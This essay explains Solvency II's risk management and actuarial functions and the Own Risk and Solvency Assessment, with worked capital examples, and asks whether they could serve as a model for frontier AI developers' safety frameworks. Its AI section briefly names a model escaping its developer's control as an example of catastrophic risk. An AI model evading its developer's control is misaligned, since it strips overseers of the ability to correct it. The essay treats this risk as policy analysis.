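# The Solvency II risk management function and the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment as models for AI developers

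## What is Solvency II, and why compare AI developers with insurers?

Solvency II is the law that sets how much capital insurance companies in the European Union must hold and how they must manage their risks. It consists of *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) and the detailed rules under it, and has applied since January 2016. Every insurer, apart from some very small firms, must have a risk management function. It must also carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), a forward-looking assessment of its risks, and report the results to its supervisor, the national authority that oversees insurers.

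The companies that train the most capable AI models also write documents about the harm their models might do. It is an open question whether a duty like the ORSA could work for them, since the harm would fall mostly on people outside the companies and no capital requirement backs the assessment. The answer depends partly on the purpose of the insurance rules, which is easiest to see from how insurers fail.

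### How an insurer fails

Most businesses pay for their inputs before they sell a product. An insurer collects premiums first and learns what its product cost only when the claims arrive, which may take months for a dented car and decades for a life policy. Economists call this the "inversion of the production cycle". It worries supervisors because, according to de Bandt and Overton's *Why do insurers fail?* (2020), the bad decisions behind a failure, from negligence to fraud, often come several years before it.

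An insurer that has charged too little still has plenty of cash until the claims arrive. It can even hide the problem by selling more policies and using the new premiums to pay old claims. In *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, Bohn and Hall (1997) studied American property and casualty insurers that had become insolvent. At more than a third of them, premium income had grown by over 50% in the two years before failure, and the growth was greater in lines of business where claims take long to arrive. This behaviour was less common where regulators had more resources.

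Romania's financial regulator, the ASF, withdrew the licence of the insurer Euroins Romania in 2023. According to the ASF statement in Romania Insider's *Romania's financial regulator withdraws license of insurer Euroins, asks for its bankruptcy*, the company had no eligible capital to cover its capital requirement in June 2022, still had none in September, and needed 2.19 billion lei to meet the requirement. The ASF had sanctioned the company 26 times in the previous three years.

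The size of Euroins' shortfall is still disputed. In March 2026, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which issues guidelines to national supervisors, published its assessment of what Euroins should have set aside for motor liability claims (EIOPA, 2026). *EIOPA report puts Euroins shortfall at up to €581 million*, an article in the trade publication Insurance Business, gives a range of €550 million to €581 million and lists weaknesses in the estimate: EIOPA relied on data that Euroins had reported to the ASF, had no access to the ASF's own control report, and did not ask the company for anything. Euroins is seeking more than €500 million in arbitration. Even when a law is built around a numerical requirement, the parties can dispute the figures for years.

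Miscalculation is only one reason insurers get into trouble. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018) covers 180 cases from 1999 to 2016, reported by national supervisors. The two most common general causes were managers or staff without the necessary skills, and poor corporate governance and control. Among the causes specific to insurance and finance, the most common was misjudging the amount to set aside for claims. The supervisors chose which cases to report, so the figures describe how insurers got into trouble but cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

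Customers are badly placed to prevent any of this. Plantin and Rochet, in *When Insurers Go Bust*, describe policyholders as the "bankers" of an insurance company because their money funds it, but say they are too scattered to monitor it. Hardly anyone reads their car insurer's accounts the way a bank reads a borrower's. The state supervises insurers on policyholders' behalf, and protecting policyholders and beneficiaries is the main objective of the European Union's directive, ahead of financial stability.

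The protection is incomplete. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021) draws on a larger sample of 219 cases. Policyholders lost something in 30% of the cases that reached resolution, the stage at which an authority takes over or winds up the firm. Taxpayers or guarantee schemes contributed money in 33% of the failures. Most of the cases date from before Solvency II. EIOPA credits the new law and mostly favourable markets with preventing some failures, but also calls Solvency II "not a zero-failure regime".

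### The three pillars

Lawyers and supervisors usually explain Solvency II as three pillars. The first contains the capital rules, which set out how to value what an insurer owns and owes and how much capital it needs on top. Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) summarises the second as covering governance and risk management, and the ORSA belongs here. The second pillar also includes the supervisory review process, in which the supervisor regularly reviews an insurer's risks, governance and capital. *The three pillar approach*, from the Austrian supervisor FMA, gives this process particular weight. The third pillar is reporting, both to the supervisor and to the public.

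The first pillar depends on three terms. **Technical provisions** are the amount an insurer sets aside for the claims it expects to pay. The directive sets their value at the amount another insurer would require to take over the obligations today. **Own funds** are the capital available to absorb losses, mostly the insurer's assets minus its liabilities. The **Solvency Capital Requirement** (SCR) is the own funds an insurer must hold to have a 99.5% probability of surviving the next year's losses. Article 101 of the directive, which EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* reproduces, expresses this as a "Value-at-Risk", the loss that the insurer has only a 0.5% probability of exceeding.

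For example, an insurer with assets of €1,000 million, technical provisions of €800 million and no other debts has own funds of €200 million. If it simulates the coming year 1,000 times and loses more than €150 million in only five runs, its SCR is about €150 million, which its own funds cover 1.33 times.

Now suppose the insurer loses €120 million in a bad year. Its own funds fall to €80 million. Policyholders are still safe, because the insurer has €880 million in assets to cover €800 million in expected claims, but its own funds are now below its SCR and it must show the supervisor how it will recover. A loss of €250 million would use up all the own funds and leave the insurer €50 million short of what it needs to pay expected claims.

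The gap between those two outcomes gives the supervisor time to act. The Minimum Capital Requirement is a second threshold, set below the SCR, and an insurer that falls under it and cannot recover quickly loses its authorisation. Insurers calculate the SCR at least once a year, using a standard formula set by law or an internal model that the supervisor has approved.

At the 99.5% level, an insurer that holds exactly its SCR has a one-in-200 chance of ruin each year, or nearly 5% over ten years if each year is independent of the last. The SCR also does not measure how bad the five worst runs were, so a firm whose worst case is a loss of €160 million can have the same SCR as one whose worst case is a loss of €10 billion.

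### What the capital rules leave out

The SCR must cover quantifiable risks, including worse-than-expected claims, falling markets, defaulting debtors and operational breakdowns. Article 101 excludes reputational damage and risks from strategic decisions. More broadly, the directive's recitals (the numbered reasons at its start) state that some risks are addressed through governance rather than capital, which is consistent with what supervisors told EIOPA about incompetent managers.

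This is why Solvency II has a second pillar. It requires every insurer to have four key functions: risk management, compliance, actuarial and internal audit. A function is a capacity to do certain work, and a small insurer may give several functions to one person, but internal audit must be kept separate. The second pillar also requires the ORSA, a regular exercise in which the insurer estimates its overall solvency needs, meaning the capital and other means it needs for all its material risks, including any the SCR doesn't count. The ORSA does not set a second capital requirement. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which amended the law, says the ORSA can take better account of risks that are hard to quantify or that take longer to appear than the single year the SCR covers, and gives climate change as an example. This reason for using the ORSA also matters a good deal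 outside insurance.

### Frontier AI developers and catastrophic risk

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests such models, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A safety framework describes how a company will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the American advocacy group ARI (2026) counts three US states with statutes on them.

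Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from an AI model. Typical examples are a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or escaping its developer's control. Laws set different thresholds for casualties or damage. The term excludes much of what people worry about in AI, such as biased hiring tools. A California State Assembly committee paper made the same distinction between the "concrete, common" risks of automated decision systems and frontier risks, which it described as speculative and remote for now but possibly catastrophic.

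Earthquake insurers face similar risks, with rare, severe losses and little data. Nobody has 200 years of comparable records from which to calculate a one-in-200-year loss directly, so insurers rely on models, scenarios and judgement. AI developers have even less history to use. A supervisor is also in a similar position with both kinds of firm. The firm knows its own business far better than any outsider does, so the supervisor has reason both to make it do the assessment and to distrust the result.

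AI developers may also resemble insurers in timing. A developer earns money from a model as soon as it goes on sale, but any harm the model makes possible may come much later. A developer that skimps on safety to get ahead of its rivals could therefore look healthy for as long as an insurer that charges too little does.

### Where the comparison strains

An ORSA concerns the insurer's own solvency. In insurance, that is a reasonable stand-in for the public interest, because policyholders lose money when the own funds run out, so a board (the directive's "administrative, management or supervisory body") that keeps the firm solvent also protects them. The overlap is imperfect, since people hit by a Euroins customer's car, for example, had not chosen Euroins. But the policy and the law limit what an insurer owes, and the insurer can add up those obligations.

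An AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people who have no contract with the developer. Suppose someone uses a model to cause €50 billion of damage, and its developer is worth €5 billion. The shareholders can lose at most €5 billion, and perhaps nothing if no court holds the company liable. An assessment of the developer's own solvency would leave out at least nine-tenths of the harm.

Insurers also share a common measure of capital, which AI developers lack. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a proposed US federal framework, wrote that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. The framework would leave a government body to develop these methods later with the firms being evaluated. Without a common measure, there is no equivalent of falling below the SCR, so a government that wants to intervene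 has to improvise. ARI complains that the Trump administration already regularly prevents model releases on unspecified criteria.

Adopting the insurers' 99.5% standard would not solve this. If each of twelve developers independently had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 6% a year and about 45% over a decade. The failure of one insurer in 200 each year is tolerable for the sake of having an insurance market, partly because guarantee schemes can often pay the customers. The same rate would not be tolerable for catastrophes that cause mass casualties.

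### Proposals to borrow from other industries

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to bring established risk management to AI developers. Under the framework, each developer would first set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then translate the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. When a model reaches a given score on a test of dangerous ability, the safeguards must reach a corresponding score.

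For governance, Campos and colleagues propose a named owner for each risk, board-level oversight and an independent audit function. An insurance supervisor would recognise most of this, although they name aviation and nuclear power as their models. They also argue that regulators, rather than companies, should in principle set the risk tolerance. Their example is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When they wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of the kind they describe.

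*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against established risk management. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its peers would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%. The companies may be only part of the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that some safety practices fit badly with established risk management methods, or may even undermine them. To stay manageable, the review left out reporting, monitoring and consultation, so it doesn't cover reporting to a supervisor, which is central to the ORSA.

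Proposals that borrow from insurance itself have focused on pricing. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, on which investors earn interest and bear the loss if a defined disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent index of its safety practices. This would give developers a financial reason to improve, but the index would need the kind of agreed measurement that the Institute for Security and Technology describes as missing. The scheme would also leave open who inside the company checks the risks and what the company must tell a supervisor. No published proposal seems to work out an ORSA for AI developers.

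## Who inside an insurer checks the risks it takes?

Under Solvency II, an insurer's own employees, or those of a firm it hires, check its risks. Solvency II relies on them because outsiders rarely see the company's decisions early enough or in enough detail to check them. Two of the four key functions assess the size of the risks. The risk management function looks at the whole company, and the actuarial function checks the estimates of future claims. Both answer to the board, which makes the decisions and bears final responsibility for them.

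The directive sets out the basic duties for these functions, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) adds detail. EIOPA's *Guidelines on system of governance*, which have applied since 2016, are more detailed still. They are not legally binding, but EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) explains that each national supervisor must either comply with them or give its reasons for not doing so, and that a supervisor that complies must make sure its insurers do too.

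### The risk management function

Article 44 of the directive, which EIOPA's *Risk Management* reproduces, requires every insurer to have a risk management system. The system consists of the strategies, processes and reporting procedures the insurer uses to identify, measure, monitor, manage and report its risks. The insurer must do this continuously, for each risk and for all of them together, and must consider how the risks depend on one another. For example, a severe storm might cause many claims and also bankrupt the reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) that was supposed to pay part of them.

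The system has to cover at least six areas: setting prices and reserves for claims, matching assets to liabilities, investment, liquidity and concentration, operational risk, and reinsurance. It also covers risks that the SCR leaves out or only partly includes. EIOPA's guidelines add reputational and strategic risks, which Article 101 excludes from the capital calculation. From 30 January 2027, when the European Union's 2025 amendments start to apply, operational risk will expressly include cybersecurity.

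The board decides how much risk the company may take. According to the guidelines, it should set the overall risk tolerance limits and approve the main risk policies. The insurer's written risk policy should set limits for each category of risk and specify how to measure it and when to run stress tests.

Article 44 requires an insurer to structure its risk management function to help put the risk management system into practice, but lists specific tasks only for insurers that use an internal model. Article 269 of the regulation, whose current wording is in EIOPA's *Risk management function*, lists the tasks that apply to every insurer. The function helps the board and the other functions run the risk management system, and monitors both the system and the company's overall risk profile. It also reports on exposures in detail and advises the board on risk, including risk in corporate strategy,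 mergers and acquisitions, and major projects and investments.

Monitoring the overall profile matters because each department sees only its own risks. Suppose a flood in one river valley would cost an insurer €60 million in claims on home policies and another €40 million in losses on mortgages that its investment department owns there. Both departments may be within their own limits, but if the board's limit for any single event is €80 million, only someone who adds the two figures will notice that the company has exceeded it.

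The function must also identify and assess emerging risks and sustainability risks. Sustainability risks, which the Commission added to the original wording later, are environmental, social or governance events that could reduce the value of investments or increase what the insurer owes. This requirement is one of the few in the rules that make someone look for risks not yet put into a formula. The insurer must consider any such risks the function identifies when it estimates its overall solvency needs in the ORSA.

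An insurer that calculates its SCR with an internal model gives the risk management function five more jobs. The function designs and implements the model, tests and validates it, documents it and every later change, analyses its performance, and tells the board about the model's weaknesses and progress in fixing them. It therefore produces the company's capital requirement as well as commenting on it.

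### What gives the function weight

A risk officer often has to bring unwelcome news to more senior people who may decide the officer's pay. Article 268 of the regulation contains most of the officer's protection. The insurer must keep each key function free from influences that could compromise its objectivity, fairness or independence. The people in it must have the authority, resources and expertise they need, and unrestricted access to all relevant information. They can approach any member of staff on their own initiative.

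This means that a risk officer who hears that the motor department has started insuring taxi fleets can ask an underwriter (the employee who decides which customers to accept and at what price) for the contracts, without going through the head of the department. The guidelines also say that an insurer's policies should require its departments to tell the key functions about any facts relevant to their work, so that the risk officer doesn't have to rely on hearing about such changes by chance.

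The function reports to the board and must tell it promptly about any major problem. Under EIOPA's guidelines, the function should report risks that could be material, and may raise other matters without being asked. It should also warn the board when an investment outside the insurer's normal business carries significant risk. The board should request information proactively and challenge what it receives.

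People who run an insurer or work in a key function must be "fit and proper", which roughly means competent and honest. The insurer must assess this itself. It must also tell the supervisor who is responsible for each key function, and the supervisor makes its own assessment of that person. EIOPA defended the amount of information this requires by pointing out that poor-quality managers had been the most common problem at insurers that failed.

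Insurers don't need the supervisor's approval before someone starts the job, at least in EIOPA's reading of the directive, although member states may require them to give advance notice. The European Union's 2025 amendments strengthened the check after appointment. People in these roles must remain fit and proper for as long as they hold them, and the supervisor has an express power to make the insurer remove someone who is not.

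The same amendments require an insurer that replaces the person responsible for a key function to give the supervisor its reasons. This could help the supervisor identify bad risk officers and protect good ones. If an insurer has replaced three heads of risk in four years, its supervisor will have three explanations to compare. However, the insurer writes those explanations, and it is unlikely to admit that an officer it replaced was right about a risk such as the taxi fleets.

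### Advice without a veto

Neither Article 44 of the directive nor Articles 268 and 269 of the regulation give the risk management function a veto. If the board wants to buy a competitor that the head of risk thinks has set aside too little for claims, the head of risk can object, but the board can still go ahead. The articles also contain no special protection against dismissal. The function has to report major problems to the board, but Article 268 doesn't require it to report them to the supervisor.

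Internal audit is a partial exception. EIOPA's guidelines suggest that an insurer's audit policy include, where relevant, the procedure that the head of internal audit must follow before informing the supervisor, which at least implies that the head of internal audit might do so. The guideline on the risk management function's tasks has no equivalent provision.

An insurer can go further than the law requires. Under the guidelines, its policies should set out the rights and powers of each key function, and the guidelines would not prevent a board from requiring the head of risk's consent for large transactions. Under the guidelines, insurers should also involve at least two of the people who run the company in every significant decision, but neither has to come from risk management.

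Limiting the function to advice makes sense. A head of risk who could block mergers would share responsibility for every merger that went ahead, and so would have a reason to defend those that went wrong. The board could also excuse a bad decision by pointing out that risk management had allowed it. When industry groups asked EIOPA to let insurers divide duties between board and management as they liked, EIOPA answered that the board's responsibility "involves more than just being held accountable if things go wrong", so its members have to do some of the work themselves.

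Advice is least effective at the companies that need it most. At many of the firms in EIOPA's study of failures and near misses, the people receiving the advice were themselves the problem. A competent risk officer can help a competent board that has overlooked something, but can do much less about a board that has decided to grow whatever the risk.

The risk management function has no veto, but EIOPA expects an insurer to document the board's decisions and how the board took information from the risk management system into account. If the board buys the competitor against advice, the minutes should show what it knew and why it went ahead. Directors therefore have a personal reason to take a warning seriously, since a supervisor may later read the minutes. The record has little effect if the warning was vague, which is one reason the function's access to information matters.

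### The actuarial function

An actuary estimates the cost of future events, such as car accidents or deaths, from data on past ones. The actuarial function applies this skill to the technical provisions, the largest uncertain number in most insurers' accounts. *Creating Effective Actuarial and Risk Management Functions under Solvency II*, by Bradley, Crowley and colleagues (2013) for the Society of Actuaries in Ireland, sorts the function's duties under Article 48 of the directive into three groups: coordinating and checking the calculation of technical provisions; giving opinions on underwriting policy and reinsurance; and contributing to risk management, including the capital calculations and the ORSA.

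The function has less formal power than some of its predecessors. In Ireland, each life insurer used to have an Appointed Actuary, who personally certified what the company owed its policyholders. Bradley and colleagues point out that under Solvency II, the board signs off on the figures and the actuaries report to the board. EIOPA has let national supervisors decide whether to keep an appointed actuary alongside the new function.

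Article 272 of the European Commission's regulation requires the actuarial function to assess whether technical provisions are sufficient and how uncertain they are. The function must deal properly with gaps in the data, decide whether the methods and assumptions suit each line of business, and check that the computer systems can support the calculation. It must also explain any material difference from one year's calculation to the next. Without this duty, an insurer could hide a shortfall by changing an assumption.

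The opinion on underwriting policy must cover whether premiums will be enough to pay future claims and expenses. Its required topics include inflation, legal risk and "anti-selection", the tendency of some policies to attract or keep riskier customers. For example, an insurer that charges careful and careless drivers the same price may lose the careful ones to a cheaper rival, leaving it with riskier customers than its price was based on. The opinion on reinsurance covers the reinsurers' credit standing and how much they would be expected to pay in stress scenarios.

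At least once a year, the function gives the board a written report on its work and the results. The report must clearly identify any deficiencies and recommend how to fix them. The board must also receive an analysis of how reliable the technical provisions are and how much they would change if each of the major risks behind them turned out differently.

### When claims exceed the estimate

The function's most useful duty under Article 272 may be to compare its past "best estimates" with what then happened and use the result to improve its current ones. Best estimates are the probability-weighted averages of future payments that form the main part of technical provisions. Under EIOPA's guidelines, the function should report material deviations to the board, investigate their causes and, where appropriate, propose changes to the assumptions and the model.

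The insurer in the earlier example has assets of €1,000 million, technical provisions of €800 million, own funds of €200 million and an SCR of €150 million. Suppose €100 million of the technical provisions is for people injured in last year's car accidents. The actuaries expected the company to pay €40 million of this during the current year and €60 million later. By the end of the year, it has paid €48 million, 20% more than expected.

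At least two explanations are consistent with the amount paid so far. The claims department may have settled cases faster than usual, paying some of next year's bills early, in which case only €52 million remains to be paid and the total is still €100 million. Or medical care may have become more expensive, in which case the remaining claims will also cost 20% more, so €72 million remains to be paid and the total is €120 million.

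To find out which is right, the actuaries look at how many claims the company closed and what each cost. They find that it closed the expected number, but at an average cost 20% above the estimate. The function therefore reports to the board that the original estimate was €20 million too low and recommends setting aside €72 million for the remaining claims. If everything else has gone to plan, and ignoring tax, interest and any change in the SCR, own funds are now €180 million, which is 1.2 times the SCR, down from 1.33 times.

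The sensitivity analysis shows the board how much larger the loss could be. If higher medical costs affect only these accidents, the loss is €20 million. If all €800 million of the technical provisions were 20% too low, the insurer would need another €160 million, and its own funds would fall to €40 million, far below the SCR. The board would want to know which other policies depend on the price of medical care.

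The finding also affects the opinion on underwriting. Suppose the insurer collects €115 million a year in premiums for this cover and spends €10 million running the business. With claims of €100 million, it makes €5 million. With claims of €120 million, it loses €15 million, and it will lose more if its low prices attract new customers. Those customers would still bring in cash at first, and the actuarial function is supposed to notice the problem before the cash runs out.

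The board may still disagree because it believes that the increase in medical costs is temporary, or that raising prices would drive customers to competitors. Article 272 gives the actuaries no power to set premiums, but they must state and explain any concerns about the technical provisions. Next year, the insurer will have another set of payments to compare with both opinions.

### Where experience runs out

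This kind of check depends on having many claims. An insurer that covers thousands of car accidents a year will soon notice a 20% error in its estimate of the average cost. It can learn very little from experience about the one-in-200-year loss that the SCR is meant to cover.

Suppose an insurer believes that a certain catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, when the true chance is 2%. If each year is independent of the others, there is an 82% chance that the catastrophe won't happen in the next ten years. If the insurer's estimate were right, the chance would be 95%. Ten years without the catastrophe are therefore almost as likely when the estimate is wrong as when it is right, so the board learns very little from them about whether the estimate is right.

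Insurers can test parts of such an estimate, for example whether a flood model correctly predicts the damage from ordinary floods, and ask whether the assumptions are plausible. But nobody can correct the final probability every year, as the actuaries did with their estimate of injury claims. For rare events, the quality of the check depends much more on the independence and competence of the person doing it, because it takes a long time to recognize a bad check from the results.

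### Checking one's own work

Independence is hardest to achieve where the same people make an estimate and check it. Article 44 makes the risk management function responsible for both designing and validating the internal model. The insurer has a financial interest in the result. If a revised model reduces the example insurer's SCR from €150 million to €130 million, its original own funds of €200 million cover the requirement 1.54 times instead of 1.33, without any change in the risks it runs. The supervisor has to approve the model, but relies on the insurer for much of its information about the model.

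Bradley and colleagues recommend that different people inside the function build the model and test it. This prevents people from checking their own work, but it does less about the interests the two groups share. Both may have the same boss, who may have promised the board a lower number.

The actuarial function has a similar problem, because it coordinates the calculation of technical provisions and then assesses whether the methods and assumptions are appropriate. Under EIOPA's guidelines, it is also expected to advise on which insurance risks the internal model should cover and how those risks depend on one another. When a large claim reveals a mistake in the model, both functions may have contributed to it.

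Combining the two functions makes this more difficult. Bradley and colleagues set out four arrangements, with the conflicts they expect from each.

| Who is responsible | Main difficulty | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A different person for each function | Small and medium-sized insurers may struggle to staff it | None needed for conflicts between the functions |
| One person for the actuarial function and some business activities, with risk management separate | The person's targets may conflict with an honest estimate of technical provisions | Check how the company measures the person's performance |
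| One person for both functions and nothing else | Nobody independent checks the work | A second competent person reviews it, and different people build and validate any internal model |
| One person for both functions and some business activities | The person checks risks that they helped to take | Oversight by an executive or board committee, outside review, or both |

The last arrangement is the most worrying because a head of actuarial and risk management who also designs products and receives a bonus for sales may lose money by reporting honestly on premiums. Under EIOPA's guidelines, insurers should address conflicts of interest that arise when they give the actuarial function extra tasks, but they can choose how.

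Combining functions also has advantages. An insurer with 15 employees would need more than a quarter of them to fill four separate roles, and the people it could find might not be good at the work. The risk management and actuarial functions also need each other's information, and the regulation requires the risk management function to cooperate closely with the actuarial function. An actuary who does both jobs will at least know about the injury claims when assessing the company's overall risk.

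### The 2025 changes for small insurers

The European Union's 2025 amendments set a rule, with exceptions, for what used to be largely a question of judgement. From January 2027, an insurer must appoint different people to carry out risk management, actuarial, compliance and internal audit work, and each function must operate independently of the others. At a "small and non-complex" insurer, however, the person responsible for the risk management function may also hold the actuarial or compliance function, do other work in the company, or sit on the board. The insurer must manage any conflicts of interest, and the combination must not compromise the person's ability to do the job.

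An insurer joins this category by notifying its supervisor that it meets certain risk-based criteria. If the supervisor doesn't object within a limited period, the insurer can use the exception automatically. It may also review its written policies, including its risk management policy, every five years instead of every year, unless the supervisor concludes that more frequent reviews are needed.

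Larger insurers can also combine functions, but only with the supervisor's approval. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) says the new rules list all the conditions for deciding whether to grant each of these concessions, which will limit supervisors' discretion. The Commission wants to stop supervisors in different countries from refusing on different grounds.

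The exception in the directive's new wording doesn't extend to internal audit. This makes sense because auditors must cover the whole system of governance, including risk management and the actuarial work. The 2015 regulation did allow an insurer to combine internal audit with another key function if this suited its risks, created no conflict of interest and avoided disproportionate costs. Under EIOPA's guidelines, auditors who come from elsewhere in the company should not audit work they did during the period under review.

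A supervisor with serious concerns about a small insurer can take away these concessions. The grounds include a breach of the SCR, a material change in the insurer's risks and an ineffective system of governance. But a small insurer's governance may become ineffective because one person holds too many roles, and that person may be the one who is supposed to report the problem to the board. A board member who also runs risk management has excellent access to the board, but helps make the decisions that risk management is supposed to question.

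An insurer that can't find suitable staff may outsource a key function to another company, often within the same group, but it remains responsible for the work. Under the guidelines, it must name someone in-house who knows enough to challenge the provider, although EIOPA accepts that this person may be less qualified than the people doing the work. A part-time overseer may struggle to dispute a specialist's internal model.

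### Fewer guidelines from 2027

EIOPA's guidelines contain many of the practical details of this system, including the record of how the board used risk information. In April 2026, EIOPA (2026) proposed shortening 13 sets of guidelines, including those on governance and the ORSA. According to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026), EIOPA aims to cut their length by at least 25% where possible, without lowering what supervisors expect of insurers. The shorter versions are due to apply from 30 January 2027, the same day as the amended directive.

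EIOPA proposes cutting about 83 of the 294 Solvency II guidelines, according to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), which summarises the response from the Actuarial Association of Europe. EIOPA says these guidelines either repeat the revised law or describe what insurers already do. The association agrees that removing repetition helps, but objects to the second argument, since insurers may behave consistently only because of the guidelines. It particularly wants to keep some of those on internal models, including guidance on reporting problems early.

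EIOPA has a point, since a board that finds its risk officer useful will keep listening after a guideline is withdrawn. At present, though, a supervisor can't easily tell that board from one that keeps good minutes because it expects someone to read them.

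## What must an insurer do in its own risk and solvency assessment?

In the ORSA, an insurer has to form its own view of its risks and what it needs to survive them. Article 45 of the directive, which EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment* reproduces, makes the ORSA part of the risk management system. EIOPA warns in the notes to its *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015) that insurers can't comply by "producing only a report or by filling templates".

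The guidelines focus on what an insurer should achieve and let it choose many of its methods, because the assessment is supposed to represent the insurer's own view.

### The three assessments

In every ORSA, an insurer must assess at least three things: how much capital, and what other means, it needs for all its material risks; whether it will comply with the rules on capital and technical provisions at all times; and how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind its SCR.

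The insurer has the most freedom in estimating its overall solvency needs. Article 262 of the regulation (in EIOPA's *Overall solvency needs*) requires the estimate to be forward-looking and to include risks the insurer could face in future because of its strategy or the economy. The insurer may choose its own probability of survival, time horizon and view of how risks depend on one another. A small insurer may need only a few simple stress tests, while a larger one may build an economic capital model, which simulates the business to estimate how much capital it needs. This model doesn't have to meet the conditions for an internal model used to calculate the SCR.

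The insurer has less freedom in assessing its compliance with the legal requirements. It may calculate its SCR only once a year, but it must meet it every day, so it must look ahead at both its SCR and its own funds. The SCR will usually rise if the business grows. Own funds can fall even if nothing goes wrong, for example if they include a long-term loan that the insurer must repay in two years. If an insurer uses adjustments or transitional measures that improve or stabilise its reported solvency, it must do the assessment both with and without them, which shows how much it depends on them.

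The actuarial function contributes to this part of the ORSA by advising on whether the insurer will keep complying with the rules on technical provisions and how uncertainty in its estimates could cause problems. In the earlier example, the actuaries who found that medical care was becoming more expensive would warn that next year's technical provisions might also be too low.

### Testing the official measure

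Solvency II sets a standard formula and, unusually for a law, also requires companies to check whether it suits them. The formula has to serve very different insurers in 27 countries, so it will fit some of them badly. Each insurer that uses it must compare its own risks with the formula's assumptions, which EIOPA has published, and look for risks that the formula leaves out, overestimates or underestimates.

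Suppose the formula treats every house in a district alike and puts an insurer's one-in-200-year flood loss at €20 million. Most of the insurer's customers live next to the river, and its own flood model puts the loss at €35 million. The insurer may have enough own funds to cover its SCR, but the SCR is too low for its risks. Its policyholders have less protection than the 99.5% standard suggests, and the ratio of its own funds to its SCR doesn't show this.

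The insurer can start with a qualitative comparison, and needn't calculate anything if this shows no significant difference. If it finds a significant difference, EIOPA expects the insurer to consider what to do. The insurer could reduce the risk, for example by selling fewer policies near the river. Or it could change how it measures the risk, by applying to use its own parameters in the formula, where the law allows this, or by developing an internal model.

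Comparing an insurer's overall solvency needs with its SCR won't usually show whether the standard formula fits, because the two figures can differ for other reasons. An insurer with an SCR of €100 million might put its overall solvency needs at €130 million only because it wants a high credit rating, which requires more capital. The figures can also differ because the insurer plans over three years instead of one, or counts on steps its managers would take in a crisis. The insurer therefore has to check the parts of the formula separately, including the assumed correlations between them.

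An insurer that uses an internal model must also check that model's assumptions. This again raises the problem of independence, because the risk management function both designs and validates the model.

Insurers also have more reason to look for risks that the formula overestimates than for risks it underestimates. Finding an overestimate could help an insurer argue for a lower SCR, while finding an underestimate could be expensive. Article 45 covers both kinds of error, but a supervisor may want to watch for insurers that only ever report overestimates.

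AI developers could face a similar question about standard tests of dangerous abilities. A test may suit one model better than another, so a low score is reassuring only if the developer has checked that the test works for its own model.

### Planning the assessment

The cycle starts with a written policy, which the board approves. The policy should describe how the insurer will carry out the ORSA, how its risks and risk tolerance limits relate to its solvency needs, the data quality it requires, and how often it will run stress tests and reverse stress tests. It should also say when the ORSA will take place, why this is often enough, and what would trigger another one early.

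The insurer then identifies its risks, with input from across the company. It should consider its assets and liabilities, commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet, and weaknesses in its own governance. It also has to consider outside changes, for example in the economy, the law, taxes or technology. For each material risk, it decides whether to hold capital, reduce the risk in some other way, or do both.

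Next, the insurer tests what would happen if things went badly. During EIOPA's consultation on the guidelines, industry groups objected that EU law didn't prescribe the stress testing and documentation that EIOPA wanted. EIOPA replied that insurers can't plan for the future without analysing possible scenarios, and can't prepare properly unless some of them are very unfavourable.

The groups also worried about the burden on smaller firms. EIOPA said it didn't intend a small insurer with simple risks to make its assessment of overall solvency needs more complex than its SCR calculation. But it refused to make the SCR calculation the general limit on how detailed an ORSA must be, because every board needs to understand the company's risks.

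### Testing a storm

Suppose an insurer has own funds of €160 million and an SCR of €100 million, a ratio of 160%. Its board has decided that this ratio should never fall below 130%. The company insures many homes on one stretch of coast, so it tests how a severe storm would affect the ratio.

The storm costs €40 million, which reduces own funds to €120 million. The SCR rises to €105 million because the insurer now has many more unpaid claims whose final cost is uncertain. The ratio falls to 114%, which is legal but below the board's limit. If reinsurance pays €25 million of the loss, own funds are €145 million and the ratio is 138%. The example ignores tax, the price of the reinsurance and its effect on the SCR.

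| | Own funds (€ million) | SCR (€ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the storm | 160 | 100 | 160% |
| After the storm, without reinsurance | 120 | 105 | 114% |
| After the storm, with reinsurance | 145 | 105 | 138% |

The insurer therefore stays within the board's limit only if its reinsurer pays at least €16.5 million of the €25 million it owes, which would give the insurer the €136.5 million of own funds it needs for a ratio of 130% after the storm. The same storm may have hit the reinsurer's other customers, so it may be unable to pay in full. If it can pay only 60% of what it owes, the insurer's ratio is 129%.

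If the contract covers only one storm a year and a second, identical storm hits a month later, own funds fall to €105 million. The insurer then has no surplus over the SCR, even if the SCR doesn't rise again.

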